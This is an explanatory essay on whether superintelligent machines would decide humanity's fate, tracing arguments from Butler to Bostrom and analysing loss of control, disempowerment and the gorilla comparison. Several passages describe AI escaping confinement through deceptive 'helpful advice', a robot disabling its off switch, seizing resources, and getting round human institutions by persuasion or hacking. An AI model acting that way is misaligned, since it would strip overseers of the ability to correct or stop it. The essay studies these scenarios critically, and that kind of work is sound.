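# Whether humanity's fate would depend on machines after superintelligence, and what losing control would mean

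## The claim and where it came from

Since the nineteenth century a few writers, at first a satirist and later mathematicians and computer scientists, have argued that machines will one day out-think the people who build them. Some of them also argued that once machines far exceed human intelligence, whether people live well, live badly or die out will depend on what the machines do, and hardly at all on what people choose.

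That conclusion makes three claims. The first is that machines will exceed us in intelligence. The second is that power will follow, so that the most intelligent machines will also control the factories, money and weapons that decide what happens. The third is that human choices will then stop mattering, meaning that the probabilities of the various outcomes would stay about the same whatever people did. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. A brilliant adviser in a locked room has intelligence but no power, so the second claim needs an argument of its own. The best-known attempt is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison with gorillas, whose survival now depends on a more intelligent species. Someone can also accept that machines will have both intelligence and power and still think that human choices matter a great deal, because people choose beforehand what kind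 of machine to build. The probabilities also multiply, so a reader who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the whole conclusion only about 51%.

The claim that humanity's fate would depend on machines leaves open whether the outcome would be good. AI pioneers Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky pictured the machines as humanity's children. In 2026, people in and around the AI companies were arguing over whether to deliberately hand authority to benevolent machines.

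### Four terms

A superintelligence is a machine, or a population of machines, that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every field of thinking. The popular *Superintelligence FAQ* defines it more briefly as a mind much more intelligent than any human, but the breadth of its abilities matters as much as the margin. A chess program on an ordinary phone can beat the world champion but cannot plan a wedding. A superintelligence would outperform humans by as wide a margin in engineering, law, medicine and persuasion all at once.

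An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through a series of actions, checking each result and adjusting, without a person directing every step. If someone asks about a trip to Lisbon, a chatbot lists some flights, while an agent compares fares, buys a ticket, puts the dates in the calendar and rebooks if the airline cancels. The difference matters here because an agent affects the world directly, whereas a machine that only answers questions affects it through whoever acts on the answers.

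Alignment is the match between what an AI system aims at and what people want it to aim at. The two can differ, as they can when parents who want to raise a keen reader pay their child for every book finished, and the child picks the thinnest books in the library. Greater ability wouldn't fix this, because the child would still be rewarded for finishing books rather than for becoming a keen reader.

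In recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs a better AI system, which is then better at designing the next one. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes machines that make themselves smarter and, because they are smarter, spot further opportunities for improvement. A workshop does something similar when it uses its lathe to cut the parts of a more accurate lathe, then uses that one to make the next. But a machinist has to think of each improvement to the lathe, while in recursive self-improvement the machine does that as well.

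### Butler and Turing

Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, wrote *Darwin Among the Machines* as a letter to The Press of Christchurch, dated 13 June 1863 and signed "Cellarius". Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier, and Butler applied its theory to machinery in a serious tone. He described watches as descendants of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He argued that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals, since people keep and improve the useful ones. People also give machines more power to regulate themselves each year, and Butler expected that power to do for machines what intellect has done for people. He concluded that humans would eventually become the inferior race, and he thought no philosophic mind could doubt that "the machines will hold the real supremacy over the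 world and its inhabitants".

Butler expected the machines to treat humans kindly. He thought humans would be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and would probably live better tame than wild. He reasoned that machines need people to feed them, repair them and above all build more of them, so the interests of the two races are inseparable. This argument holds only while machines need people, and he offered no other reason to expect kindness. He partly recognized this limit. He noted that machinery already helped to make machinery, and allowed that machines might one day reproduce without human help, though he thought that day very remote.

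Butler's letter ends with a call to destroy every machine at once, and adds that if people reply that this is impossible, they prove that their servitude has already begun. The argument is witty but weak. People cannot do without wheat either, but wheat does not rule them, because it makes no choices. To show that people who depend on machines are ruled by them, Butler needed machines that choose, and in 1863 he could only hint at them. He did supply the whole outline of the claim, including the idea that supremacy could pass to machines through many small improvements that people themselves want.

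Butler enlarged the letter in 1865 for a London paper, *The Reasoner*, and wrote a further article that treated machines from a different point of view. In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, he imagined a country whose people had done what the letter advised and destroyed their advanced machines, after reading a learned treatise on the danger. The Erewhonians act in time, whereas the letter had mockingly suggested that it was already too late.

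Alan Turing, the mathematician who developed much of the theory of computing, took up the idea in 1951, when only a handful of electronic computers existed. He gave the talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) on a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He thought that once machines had begun to think, they would soon outstrip human powers, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, and referred his listeners to *Erewhon*. Turing added a reason based on how computers work, which is that his machines go on learning by themselves, whereas Butler's improve only as fast as people improve them.

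Turing described a gentler possibility to the public that year in *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), a lecture the BBC broadcast on 15 May. He said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel "greatly humbled" as a species. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes this remark as one of the earliest warnings about superintelligence. In this scenario, people still control machines that are more intelligent than they are. The prediction in his other talk therefore depends on such machines also gaining power over people, and Turing did not explain how they would prevent people from turning them off.

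### Wiener on machines that outrun their makers

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) responded to people who had dismissed Butler. They assumed that nothing comes out of a machine that its maker has not put in, so people can interfere with it at any time. Wiener thought this was false, and his counterexample was IBM's working draughts (checkers) programs.

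A simple game-playing program scores each possible move by weighting factors such as pieces won and freedom of movement, then plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also pauses now and then to review past games, works out which weights would have best fitted the games that were won, and continues with those weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this practice, the machine clearly outplayed its programmer. It was still clumsy in the endgame, and chess programs had reached only a fair amateur level, but the programmer no longer knew in advance what his machine would do.

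Wiener then argued that a machine need not be smarter than people to escape their correction, because it may finish its task before anyone has understood what it was doing. He compared this to ataxia, a condition in which the muscles are sound but the patient gets no signal of where the limbs are, and so falls. People may likewise be able to turn a machine off but not know until too late that they should. One of his examples was a bottle factory that a machine runs for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Another was a machine trained on war games to decide when to launch missiles. If the rules of the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win by those rules while the nation is destroyed.

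This is a better answer to Turing's power switch than anything Turing gave, and an early statement of the alignment problem. Wiener wrote that people who start a machine they cannot efficiently interfere with had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He compared the problem to slavery. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but the two do not go together, and many clever Greek slaves must have ended up directing their Roman masters.

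Wiener showed that people can lose control of a particular machine's behaviour, which is much less than losing control of the future. A draughts program that beats its programmer has surprised him within a game, but it has no aims outside the game and he can switch it off. Wiener also believed that the brain would remain superior at some level of thinking for a long time. His argument about speed does not require superintelligent machines, though, so it would hold even if superintelligence never arrived.

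### Good's last invention

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote what may be the most compact early version of the claim. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine, with all the problems of science and technology passing to machines. Whether the result was utopia or the extermination of the human race would "depend on how the problem is handled by the machines". But he added that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, which implies that people could influence the outcome through the aims they build in at the start.

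The better-known version came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us" how to control it.

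That proviso makes the promise of endless leisure depend on a condition that somebody has to meet. The condition is odd because it relies on the machine to explain how to keep it under control. Good was not pessimistic about this. He opened the paper by stating that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he saw danger in going without one too. But he declined to guess on what principles the later machines would work, because other machines would be designing them.

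Good's three-line argument has some gaps. Large organisations with laboratories and factories design computers, and a machine that surpasses any single person does not automatically surpass all of those people together, though running many copies of it might close that gap. Machines that design better machines also do not guarantee an explosion. Suppose that each generation improves on the last by half as much as the generation before did. The gains are then 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and their total never exceeds 2. An explosion requires each gain to produce another that is at least nearly as large, or that arrives so much sooner that its smaller size does not matter. Good assumed something like this without arguing for it. He also thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century, which proved wrong.

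### Vinge's Singularity

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) turned these ideas into a forecast. Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computing at San Diego State University, gave the paper at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He called it the Singularity, a point past which existing models of the future stop working, and described it as a runaway "beyond any hope of control". He thought Good's machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

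The new material is his argument that safeguards would fail. He argued that laws would not stop the work, because each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban would only determine who gets it first. He thought confinement would fail too, and asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would then take about half a minute of the captors' time, and within a few such years the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would also lead to escape. He also argued that strict rules built into the machine's mind would make it less capable than an unrestricted rival, so competition would favour the more dangerous model.

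Two of these three arguments depend on competition, so they are only as strong as the assumption that rivals cannot agree on limits and check that the others keep to them. Vinge more or less took that assumption for granted. The house argument requires captors who act on advice they do not understand. They could refuse, but then they would get little use out of their prisoner. Vinge accepted that the Singularity might never happen. He wrote that if single nerve cells compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, and progress in hardware could level off before superintelligence emerged.

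Vinge then made a concession that fits poorly with the rest of his paper. He called humans "the initiators" and argued that small things set off even the largest avalanche. People are free to establish the initial conditions, he wrote, though it may not be clear which nudge is the right one. Good had located the human contribution in the machine's aims, while Vinge located it more generally in the starting conditions. On a close reading, both held that human choices matter, but only for a limited time.

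### AI in late 2026

As of early October 2026, AI agents write software, produce mathematical proofs and work for hours with little supervision. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tests can reliably measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days' length while people direct it and set the priorities, so part of Good's loop now exists, with humans still involved. There is no agreement that any system is superintelligent, or even that one has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability across the board. When the ARC Prize Foundation published the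 scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its puzzle-like test environments in September 2026, it stated that it was not claiming the model was AGI. Forecasts of arrival also mostly concern AGI, and they vary widely. In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus pointed to October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported a median of 2050 among its experts, using a demanding definition and assuming that AGI arrives this century. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a roughly 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

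## What it means to control one's future, and to lose that control

The programmer whose draughts machine learned to beat him lost control of a program, and nothing else in his life changed. Writers on AI also use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer steer what happens to them, and they often treat the two losses as one event. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought based on inferring the second loss from the first. Its members hold that humanity will lose control of superintelligent AI once it exists, and that the result will be extinction or, at the very least, permanent disempowerment. Inferring the loss of our future from the loss of a machine needs a separate argument, because either can happen without the other.

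### Losing a machine and losing the future

Losing control of an AI system is different from losing control of humanity's future. Air Canada lost control of an AI system in a small way when its chatbot gave customers discounts against company policy, but humanity's future was unaffected. Even if every AI system obeyed its user perfectly, many users could order theirs to forge documents for lawsuits. If the forgeries multiplied until judges could no longer establish what had happened, people would have lost one of their main ways of settling disputes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites the Air Canada case and also points to courts that are already struggling with AI-generated fake evidence.

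People can also control a result without controlling everything that contributes to it. A shepherd with a good dog can bring the flock home even though he cannot direct each sheep. People could therefore conceivably keep control of what they care about while sharing the world with machines they do not command.

The best-known official definition of loss of control concerns the machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counts a scenario as loss of control when at least one general-purpose AI system runs "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this wording for emergency planning because it leaves out lesser mishaps, such as a mistaken airline discount, that don't need a crisis team. But the wording doesn't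 cover what people can still do with their lives. A general-purpose system that had copied itself onto thousands of computers, would be extremely costly to remove, and did nothing but play chess against itself would meet the definition, while the flood of forged evidence would not.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a similar definition, in which AI systems come to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". It adds that people might release highly autonomous systems on purpose, or AI systems might gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. The gradual route is harder to fit to the definition, because there may be no moment at which any system escapes human control.

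### Setting goals and reaching them

Chin and colleagues complain that even people who write at length about losing control rarely explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of states, that someone wants. A gambler who wins the lottery did not control the outcome, because he could not win reliably. People who want the sun to rise always get what they want, but they do not control the sunrise, because it would happen anyway.

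The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes close to this idea in its chapter on individual autonomy, which describes self-rule as the effective ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. Chin and colleagues extend much the same idea from individuals to companies, countries and humanity as a whole, and list four conditions that anyone in control must meet.

To control their future, people must be able to change their goals as well as set them. A job seeker who keeps failing may apply elsewhere, or give up on work and retire early. If a machine faithfully carried out humanity's wishes as they stood in 1800 and accepted no further instructions, people would have lost control because they could no longer change its goals. Humanity's goals emerge from billions of people arguing, trading and imitating one another, though the United Nations' development goals and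 the Kyoto Protocol on climate come close to explicit ones. Chin and colleagues worry that people might voluntarily give up the ability to set and change goals, and point to the growing support for letting AI succeed humanity.

People also need a working control loop, in which they sense what is happening, decide what to do, intervene, and then look again. Chin and colleagues give the ozone layer as a successful example. Scientists detected the thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, the bans took effect, and the layer is gradually recovering. In Wiener's bottle factory, the sensing fails, because the owner learns too late that he should have stopped the factory. Deciding can fail too, because a decision-maker needs a reasonably good model of whatever it is trying to steer. If machines changed the world faster than people could understand it, people might still have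 every means of intervening but not know which to use.

Requisite variety, a term from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, means having enough different responses to deal with whatever happens in the environment. A heating system lacks it if it is too weak for a blizzard, or if it is powerful but checks the temperature only once a year. If a town faces ten kinds of emergency that each need a different response, and it can mount only six of those responses, four kinds will overwhelm it, however well it handles the others. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system could do from what it will actually do, because a powerful heater doesn't help in a blizzard if its owner never turns it above half power.

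Humanity's variety comes largely from its many peoples and institutions, which make different mistakes. Chin and colleagues fear that this variety is shrinking as decisions pass to a few similar AI models, and cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the market for business access to language models by late 2025. Such concentration makes shared errors more likely, though it does not prove that decisions have become alike. People can also lose skills. One clinical study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. But the report treats the idea that such losses could add up across a society as highly speculative.

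The last condition is goal alignment, meaning that the goals of the parts must serve the goals of the whole where the two overlap. This sense is broader than the match between an AI system and its makers. A delivery company needs its drivers to want to arrive on time, but it doesn't matter to the company whether they also want to learn the guitar. Humanity's parts include the algorithms that choose what people read, which often optimize for engagement while the people reading want to understand the world. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on roughly 5,000 users of X in which switching on the algorithmic feed made political attitudes more conservative, and switching it off again did not undo the change. The experiment is good evidence that a feed can shift opinions, but only weak evidence for the much larger claim that feeds are changing humanity's goals.

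The framework has drawbacks. It treats humanity as a single agent with desires, although countries at war want opposing outcomes. It also counts everyday setbacks as losses of control, which Chin and colleagues accept, giving missed trains and lost elections as examples. They reply that one always has to specify who is in control and at what level, and that the failures to fear are the ones people cannot recover from. They also point out that losing control doesn't require superintelligence, since much weaker AI can already disrupt each of the four conditions.

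### Influence, outcomes and permission

In everyday talk about control, people mix together how good an outcome is, how much their choices affect it, and whose permission they need. An example with made-up numbers shows how these differ. Suppose people must choose between policy A, which leads to a good outcome with probability 0.9, and policy B, which does so with probability 0.2. Their influence is the difference their choice makes to that probability, which is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Now suppose a machine is powerful enough to settle the matter itself.

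| Situation | Chance of a good outcome under A | Chance under B | People's influence | Whose permission people need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Nobody's |
| Indifferent machine | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | The machine's |
| Kind ruler | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | The machine's |
| Machine that defers but could stop | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 while it defers | The machine's |

The kind ruler produces the best outcome in the table but leaves people with exactly as little influence as the indifferent machine does. If people pick A with probability *p*, their chance of a good outcome without a machine is 0.2 + 0.7*p*, which is below 0.6 whenever *p* is less than 4/7, or about 57%. A population below that threshold would do better, on average, under the indifferent machine, despite having no influence. So someone who objects to losing influence cannot assume that the outcome would be worse.

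While the deferring machine defers, having it differs from having no machine only in the last column. The difference affects how much influence people can expect to have later. If the machine has a 90% chance of continuing to defer in each decade, and permanently becomes the indifferent machine if it ever stops, the chance that it is still deferring after five decades is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The influence people can expect to have by then is 0.59 × 0.7, or about 0.41.

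The example also shows why Chin and colleagues needed their clause about foregone conclusions. Under the kind ruler, people who want a good outcome nearly always get one, but they don't control it, because they would get it whatever they chose. Influence is not enough for control either, because people also have to know what their choices do. If A and B were two unmarked buttons, the choice between them would still shift the chance of a good outcome by 0.7, but people guessing at random would get a good outcome only 55% of the time.

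### Three forms of disempowerment

A machine could take away people's influence without changing their daily lives, or do the reverse. Bales (2024) distinguishes three losses in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, a philosophical analysis of what would follow if AI systems seized power.

Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, where power is the ability to make people do things they would not otherwise do. Power over someone can be legitimate, as when a basketball coach directs the training of players who have agreed to it and benefit from it. Some philosophers count the ability to interfere as domination even if nobody ever uses it, but Bales concentrates on power that AI systems actually exercise. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build decent lives, with food, shelter, friends and something worth doing. Disenfranchisement means that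 humanity loses its say over the decisions that shape civilisation. The loss is to the species as a whole, so a human dictator who ran the world would not disenfranchise humanity in this sense.

The kind ruler in the invented example disenfranchises people without incapacitating them. Bales gives a more extreme case, in which humans keep control of most of Earth while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. People might live well and govern themselves, yet have no say in nearly everything the AI civilisation does. He leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment, since humanity does not run the galaxy today and would be losing a future opportunity rather than control it already has. How serious the loss is depends on how much one thinks humanity would otherwise have done with the rest of the galaxy.

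A loss of control is relative when people's share of power shrinks because someone else's power grows faster, and absolute when people can do less than they could before. Suppose people direct all of the world's 100 units of resources today, and 150 units out of 15,000 a century later. They direct 50% more resources than before, but their share has fallen from 100% to 1%. The galaxy case works the same way. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, reserves the word "absolute" for harsher cases, in which states stop serving human interests and threaten even basic freedoms. A relative loss may still lead to an absolute one, because whoever holds the other 99% could take the remaining 1%.

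Bales's most useful argument is that AI systems could become very powerful without disempowering anyone. Illegitimate power over people always disempowers them, but one party can gain power to do things without taking any away from others. A researcher who cures cancer becomes richer and more capable, and so do the patients. AI systems are usually expected to seek power because money, energy and technology help with almost any goal, and these are all forms of power to do things. Concluding directly from this that people would lose out confuses power to do things with power over people.

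People lose out only if further conditions hold. Bales thinks incapacitation and disenfranchisement depend most on whether some AI systems have very large-scale, long-term goals for which more resources are always better. Domination depends on how capable the machines are. A weak machine cannot rule people, and an extremely capable one has little reason to, since it gains nothing from their labour and has nothing to fear from their resistance. The danger of being ruled is therefore greatest in between, in what Bales calls the Goldilocks zone, though he is unsure whether that zone exists. Even there, trade might take fewer resources than force. A machine far beyond the zone could still harm people by taking the land and energy they need, without ruling them. Bales concludes that existing arguments for the most extreme premises are speculative and that the matter is unsettled.

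### When a loss is permanent

People can lose influence and regain it, as a country does when an occupying army leaves. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) propose that a loss of control should count as an existential catastrophe only if humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and has permanently lost every realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on machines is not enough by itself, and neither is a temporary delegation or interruption of control. People can have meaningful influence without supervising every action, as long as working institutions allow them to shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements.

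Sienicki and Sienicki keep two quantities apart. One, which they write as *H*, describes how much effective influence people have at a given moment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other, *Q*, is the probability that people will avoid permanent loss, given that some hazardous process is under way:

*Q* = 1 − P(permanent loss of influence | hazardous process)

The occupied country has a low *H* and perhaps a high *Q*. A comfortable society can have a high *H* because it still makes its own decisions, but a falling *Q* because it is discarding the skills and institutions it would need to take back the decisions it has delegated. It is harder to worry about the comfortable society because everything in it still works.

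The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers cases where regaining control is impossible and cases where it is extremely costly. The loss could be permanent in the first kind, but not in the second if people could realistically regain control anyway. Nobody can observe permanence directly, since people who had not regained influence by 2200 might still do so later. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss therefore has to explain what would block every way back. This is easier to explain for a single superintelligence determined to keep its position than for a large collection of useful software that people could replace piece by piece.

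A ruler that would step down if asked is a harder case. If asking reliably worked, people would still have some influence, since they could make the very large choice to take back control. If the ruler might refuse, depending on its judgement at the time, then the ruler would decide whether people got their influence back. I would count that as a loss that may or may not be permanent.

Handing over decisions can increase control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to Kulveit and colleagues, objects to treating every handoff to AI as a loss, since aligned systems might be wiser and less selfish than people and could increase "our effective control of the situation". This is reasonable, but much depends on whether people can still refuse and still understand enough to know when they should. A patient who hires a surgeon delegates every cut and gains control over her illness, provided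 that she can still refuse the next operation.

### The objection that humanity never had control

Some critics reject the whole discussion of losing control because they think people never had control to lose. Chin and colleagues attribute this argument to Lee (2021). It has considerable merit. Markets set prices that no individual chose, states draw people into wars that most of them did not want, and evolution shaped the desires behind every choice people make. Humanity set a goal for limiting emissions in the Kyoto Protocol, but global emissions kept rising. Chin and colleagues also discuss the social theorists Watson and Brezovec, who argued in 2025 that outsiders can disturb a social system but cannot command it.

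A claim by Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, gives the objection a new form. In a talk at Harvard in November 2025, he argued that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures are already superintelligences, because they can do things that individuals cannot. The Harvard Gazette's report on the talk, *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), described his view as the idea that superintelligence has been here for thousands of years. Weyl was not arguing that people have no control, but if he is right, people have lived under more capable powers since the first temples and kingdoms, and a superintelligent machine would be one more of them.

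The objection assumes that control is all or nothing. Chin and colleagues agree that nobody has ever had complete control, but they still find a clear difference between people who can push a system towards what they want and people who cannot. If markets and states had already reduced humanity's influence from 0.7 to 0.3 in the invented example, a machine that reduced it to 0 would still take away the influence that remained. The ozone layer is a real case of people setting a shared goal and approaching it. Climate change shows how unusual that success was, but one success is enough to refute the claim that humanity has never had control.

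A stronger reply is that the older powers need people in order to function. Kulveit and colleagues note that states have always had an interest in preserving themselves, but that their dependence on human populations held them back. A king needs soldiers who will march and farmers who will pay taxes, a company needs staff and customers, and a religion needs believers. In Weyl's own example, Japanese factories after the Second World War gave line workers selected information about the wider production process, and the workers found ways to improve their own steps. The factory achieved more than any of them could have alone, but it depended on them for the improvements. Weyl also warned that digital systems become dangerous when they are separated from people, because they lose the feedback that keeps them stable. A superintelligent machine that could run its own power stations, laboratories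 and police would not need anyone's participation.

This reply applies less well to evolution, which never depended on anyone's consent. But evolution has no plans and cannot respond when people thwart it, as they do by using contraception. A superintelligence could notice what people were doing and stop them.

Being needed gives people leverage only when they can withhold what others need from them, and usually only when enough of them do it together. For most of history, most people could not do this. Slave economies, for example, depended entirely on the labour of slaves, who had almost no say in how those economies ran. The leverage that machines might remove is therefore real but very unevenly spread, and people who live where strikes, elections and boycotts work would notice its loss most.

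## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

At first, people could still unplug a superintelligent machine. It would own nothing, and would run on chips and power that people owned, in a building they owned. It would have to use its intelligence to escape their control before humanity's future depended on it. Many writers who expect this start from a comparison with gorillas.

### The gorilla argument

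In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom pointed out that what happens to gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. He thought that machines with greater general intelligence than ours could become very powerful, and that people would then be in the gorillas' position. His reasoning has four premises:

1. Humans dominate other animals because humans are more intelligent.
2. Machines will become much more intelligent than humans.
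3. The machines' advantage in intelligence will turn into an advantage in power, as the human advantage did.
4. When one party is far more powerful than another, its choices settle what happens to the weaker party.

It follows that what happens to humans will depend on what the machines do.

The mountain gorillas of the Virunga range in central Africa illustrate premise 4. Counts found about 250 of them in 1981 and about 600 in 2016. Their numbers had fallen because of poaching and because farmers cleared the forest, which they did to get land and not out of ill will towards the gorillas. Rangers, vets and paying tourists brought the numbers back up. The gorillas lived in much the same way throughout, so they had almost no influence on either the decline or the recovery.

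The gorilla example is only one precedent for premise 3, and it gives no reason to believe premise 2. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, defends premise 2 in *The Problem* (2024). Human brains stopped growing partly because a wider birth canal would have made walking harder, whereas engineers can sometimes give an AI system ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Within a year, programs that play the board game Go went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

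These are good reasons to think that human intelligence is not the upper limit, but they don't show when machines will pass it. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which 69.6% thought superintelligence would require a further technological breakthrough. If they are right, premise 2 could still become true, but later.

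### Why most goals would favour gaining power

A machine with no goals would not use its intelligence to gain power. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that almost any goal would be enough to make it do so. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stop people from doing so, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

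Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the robot would deliver the coffee with probability 0.95 if nobody interfered, and that there is a 10% chance someone will switch it off on the way. Its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. If it can disable the switch without reducing its chances in some other way, that rises to 0.95. The same calculation applies to a robot that fetches tea or sorts stamps. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, a term that also covers the reasons most machines would have for acquiring money and energy.

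Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI combine this argument with a claim about how companies build AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they point out that engineers grow a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour looks right, rather than designing its goals part by part. Nobody can tell from those numbers what goals the system ended up with. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have strange goals, including some it could always serve better with more matter and energy. Such a machine would have a reason to take control of the resources people live on, though whether it would have any reason to spare people is a separate question.

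The argument applies to most goals, but more strongly to some than to others. Bales noted that much depends on whether a machine has large-scale, long-term goals. A robot that only wants to deliver one cup of coffee by nine o'clock would gain almost nothing from owning an extra power station, and seizing one would probably delay the delivery.

Russell also proposed a machine that would leave its off switch alone because it is uncertain what people want, and he and his colleagues analysed it in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017). Suppose a robot assigns a 60% probability to its owner welcoming coffee, which would be worth +1 to her, and a 40% probability to coffee being a nuisance, worth −1. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it lets her switch it off whenever she doesn't want coffee, the expected value is 0.6, because the bad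 outcome never happens. So a robot designed to give her what she wants has a reason to protect the switch.

This reason weakens as the robot learns more. If the owner decides wrongly with probability *e*, letting her decide is worth 0.6 − *e*, which beats 0.2 only while *e* is below 0.4. More generally, a robot that thinks its plan is probably right should defer only if its owner makes mistakes less often than the plan would be wrong. A superintelligence's plans might be wrong so rarely that no human could meet that standard. Russell's design therefore works best while the machine still knows fairly little, which is also when it poses the least danger to people.

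### Whether the comparison with gorillas holds

Critics of premise 1 say that humans came to dominate through culture and numbers, and that individual intelligence had little to do with it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes a version of this case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, whose leaders died in 1861 in a part of inland Australia where Aboriginal people lived well. The explorers ate a local fern, nardoo, but did not know how to prepare it safely. They were no less intelligent than the local people, but they lacked knowledge accumulated over many generations.

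Henrich is right that one clever human alone in the wild has little power. But culture requires intelligence, which is why chimpanzees can live beside villages for centuries without taking up farming. Machines could also share knowledge far more easily than people. If one copy of a program learns a skill, its makers can give the skill to a million others, whereas each child has to learn to read from the beginning. So culture is a reason to worry less about a single brilliant machine in a laboratory and more about a large population of machines that learn from one another.

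Mosquitoes are a problem for premise 4. People are vastly more intelligent than mosquitoes and have tried to get rid of the dangerous species for more than a century, yet malaria still kills around 600,000 people a year. Viruses have no intelligence, and humanity has eradicated only one that infects people, smallpox. The usual reply is that humans resemble gorillas more than mosquitoes. A mosquito population can recover from mass killing within weeks, while people take nearly twenty years to raise a new generation and depend on farms that are easy to find. This is a good reply about human survival, but premise 4 is still too strong, because a huge advantage in intelligence has not let people decide everything that happens to a pest.

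People will also design the first superintelligent machines, or at least the machines that design them, whereas gorillas did not design humans. This difference is important, but how much it helps depends on how well people can shape the goals a machine ends up with.

### Why clever people take orders

Intelligence does not determine who gives orders among people. General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, ran the project that built the atomic bomb and directed some of the best physicists alive. President Truman, who had no college degree, authorized the bomb's use. In 1954, the American government revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the brilliant physicist who had led the bomb laboratory. These cases count against premise 3, which implies that intelligence converts smoothly into power.

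Defenders of premise 3 reply that the gap in intelligence between Groves and Oppenheimer was tiny compared with the gap between a human and a gorilla. Oppenheimer could not think a thousand times faster than Groves or copy himself, and other physicists could check his work. There are few examples of a much less intelligent party directing a much more intelligent one, although Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop neural networks, cites a baby's control over its mother.

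The size of the gap explains only part of this. Oppenheimer obeyed because soldiers guarded the laboratory, the government paid for everything in it, and a physicist who tried to seize power would have needed thousands of other people to go along with him. The physicists' intelligence gave them no way around those institutions. A machine might get around them by persuading people or breaking into their computers. It might not need to if machines had already replaced the soldiers and officials. So power depends on other people's cooperation, and a superintelligence would become powerful only if it could get that cooperation or do without it.

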